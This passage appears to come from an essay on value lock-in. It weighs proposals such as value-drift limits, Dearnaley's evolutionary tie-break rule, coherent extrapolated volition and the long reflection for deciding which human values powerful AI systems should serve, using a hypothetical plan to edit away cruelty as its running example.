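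But the vote would change later voters. The next plan might edit children to agree with the ruling party, and if it passed, later voters would approve it every time. The founders could forbid edits that make voters less able to change their minds, but they would then fix part of the voters' character as well as the voting rules. They would also have to decide whether people less capable of cruelty are less able to change their minds about cruelty.

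Even without editing, a list of approved methods may be hard to apply. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what we should say if a pleasant ten-minute conversation could also brainwash someone. Most people approve of conversation and disapprove of brainwashing, and the two are now easy to tell apart. The AI systems in the persuasion trials were far too weak to erase this distinction. If a later system could, a rule that permitted free discussion would also let whoever controlled that system decide the vote on cruelty.

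Armstrong would instead limit how far values can move from where they began. Enforcing such a limit requires a way to measure the distance. Dearnaley suggests comparing how two ethical systems answer a large set of moral questions, with more weight on important ones. If the limit were a 5 per cent difference, a plan to remove cruelty that changed 1 per cent of the answers would be allowed.

An edit that removed sympathy for foreigners might also change 1 per cent of the answers, and the limit would allow it, because it measures only the distance values move, not the direction. The limit's effect also depends on when it starts. If European governments had set one in 1700, it would have protected an acceptance of slavery. The limit does stop a long series of small steps like Marta's, since the steps add up, but after five useful edits in the same direction it would also block a sixth, even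 a very good one.

Dearnaley's own compromise treats changes in culture differently from changes in biology. An AI system would serve whatever values people had at the time, and use evolved human instincts to break ties. It would ignore value changes that someone had caused by harming people, for example through lies, addiction or trauma. If people had altered their genes, the system would count their new values only if they could survive and compete at least as well as before in some natural environment with Stone Age tools. Otherwise it would work out what they would have valued with an unaltered genome and serve that. Value changes from brain implants would almost never count.

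Dearnaley tests this on psychopathy, assuming for the sake of argument that it is mainly genetic and affects 2 to 4 per cent of people. Psychopaths may have persisted because a few people can benefit from exploiting a trusting majority. If so, a population without them would be unstable in nature, since psychopathy could evolve again. Even after the last psychopath had died, the system would still give weight to what psychopaths would have wanted. For it to stop, engineers would also have to make everyone else good at spotting and excluding psychopaths.

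The cruelty plan would probably fail for a similar reason, because people who could never be cruel might do badly against enemies who could. A version that left people able to be harsh towards anyone who attacked them might pass. It would resemble Dearnaley's other example, in which engineers reduce war by removing people's tendency to see their enemies as less than human, except against groups that have already begun to treat others that way. Peaceful groups would never trigger the exception, but they could still defend themselves.

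It is unclear why a value should count for more because it would have helped someone survive on the savannah. Bostrom and Ord's remark about cruelty is a direct objection, since evolution selects for reproduction, not kindness. Dearnaley offers the proposal tentatively and admits another problem. Culture could still change, but the rule itself would be locked in, because it works only if AI systems will enforce it against later generations who want to drop it. This would give people today a veto long after their deaths, which Dearnaley sees as necessary to prevent unlimited drift.

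### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. The system would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those wishes strongly agreed. Yudkowsky intended this as a starting point that people could later replace.

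The plan's present support from nine in ten people would not settle the matter. The system would have to work out whether the supporters would still want it once they understood all its effects, including any on surgeons. It would also have to work out what cruel people would want. Some probably wish they were kinder, so their extrapolated selves might support the plan, but others might remain cruel however much they learned. Yudkowsky wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to impose it, so a determined minority might be able to stop compulsory editing while leaving people free to choose the edit for themselves.

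The proposal relies on people's higher-order desires, which can themselves be edited. If the plan went ahead first, the system would extrapolate from people who had never enjoyed cruelty and who would probably approve of the plan. If the system acted first, it would also extrapolate from people who did enjoy cruelty, and might reach a different answer. So whoever decides when to switch the system on has some control over the result.

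The extrapolation may also be impossible to carry out as described. Dearnaley points out that predicting how people would grow up together means predicting a whole society, in which tiny differences can grow into large ones. An early accident might, for example, lead two extrapolated societies to disagree about cruelty. The society would also contain AI systems as capable as the one making the prediction, so that system could not simulate their decisions much faster than they would happen in reality. At best, it might get a rough spread of possible futures, and it would still need a rule for choosing among them.

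Carlsmith adds that the proposal probably wouldn't satisfy Lewis either. Everyone alive today would be a tiny share of the people whose values the system might affect, however carefully it consulted them. Lewis would still see them as one generation imposing its preferences on all the others.

### Waiting before irreversible steps

Ord and MacAskill propose that humanity should postpone such decisions. In *The Precipice*, Ord recommends first making the risk of extinction or permanent collapse very low, then spending as long as necessary working out what a good future would be, and only then making irreversible choices. He calls the middle stage the long reflection, and MacAskill's long period of debate would serve the same purpose.

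Waiting can be worth a lot even if it improves the final decision only slightly. Suppose civilization will last a million years, and a permanent choice made today has a 50 per cent chance of being good and otherwise makes the future worthless. A thousand years of reflection would use up 0.1 per cent of that time. Even if those years were worth nothing in themselves, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good choice above about 50.05 per cent.

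Under this approach, the government would not edit every newborn yet. It might offer adults a reversible treatment, study the side effects, and leave enough people unedited that society could still change its mind. These steps would answer several of the objectors' worries. But if a million people a year suffer serious cruelty that editing every newborn would have prevented, a thousand years of waiting means a billion victims. In the calculation, this loss is small because a thousand years is short compared with a million, but the victims could reasonably disagree.

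The reflection also needs protection while it lasts, because new generations would replace old ones, companies would sell new drugs, and faster-growing groups might take over. Hanson's objection that only a strong central power could prevent all this also applies here, and such a power could use its position to influence the result. The institution described in *AGI and Lock-in*, which only endorsed processes can change, would be one way to limit that power, but deciding what to endorse would be difficult.

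Carlsmith argues that if people refuse to influence the values of future generations, chance, natural selection and less scrupulous people will shape them instead, and he sees no reason to think any of these has a better right to do so. He still wants civilization to become far wiser before it makes irrevocable choices, and he wants the process to be fair, inclusive and well informed.

Somebody would also have to decide when the reflection was over. If the decision had to be unanimous, a few people who enjoyed cruelty could delay it forever. If a majority could decide, much would depend on how many people had already taken the optional treatment, since they would judge the plan without the desire it was meant to remove.
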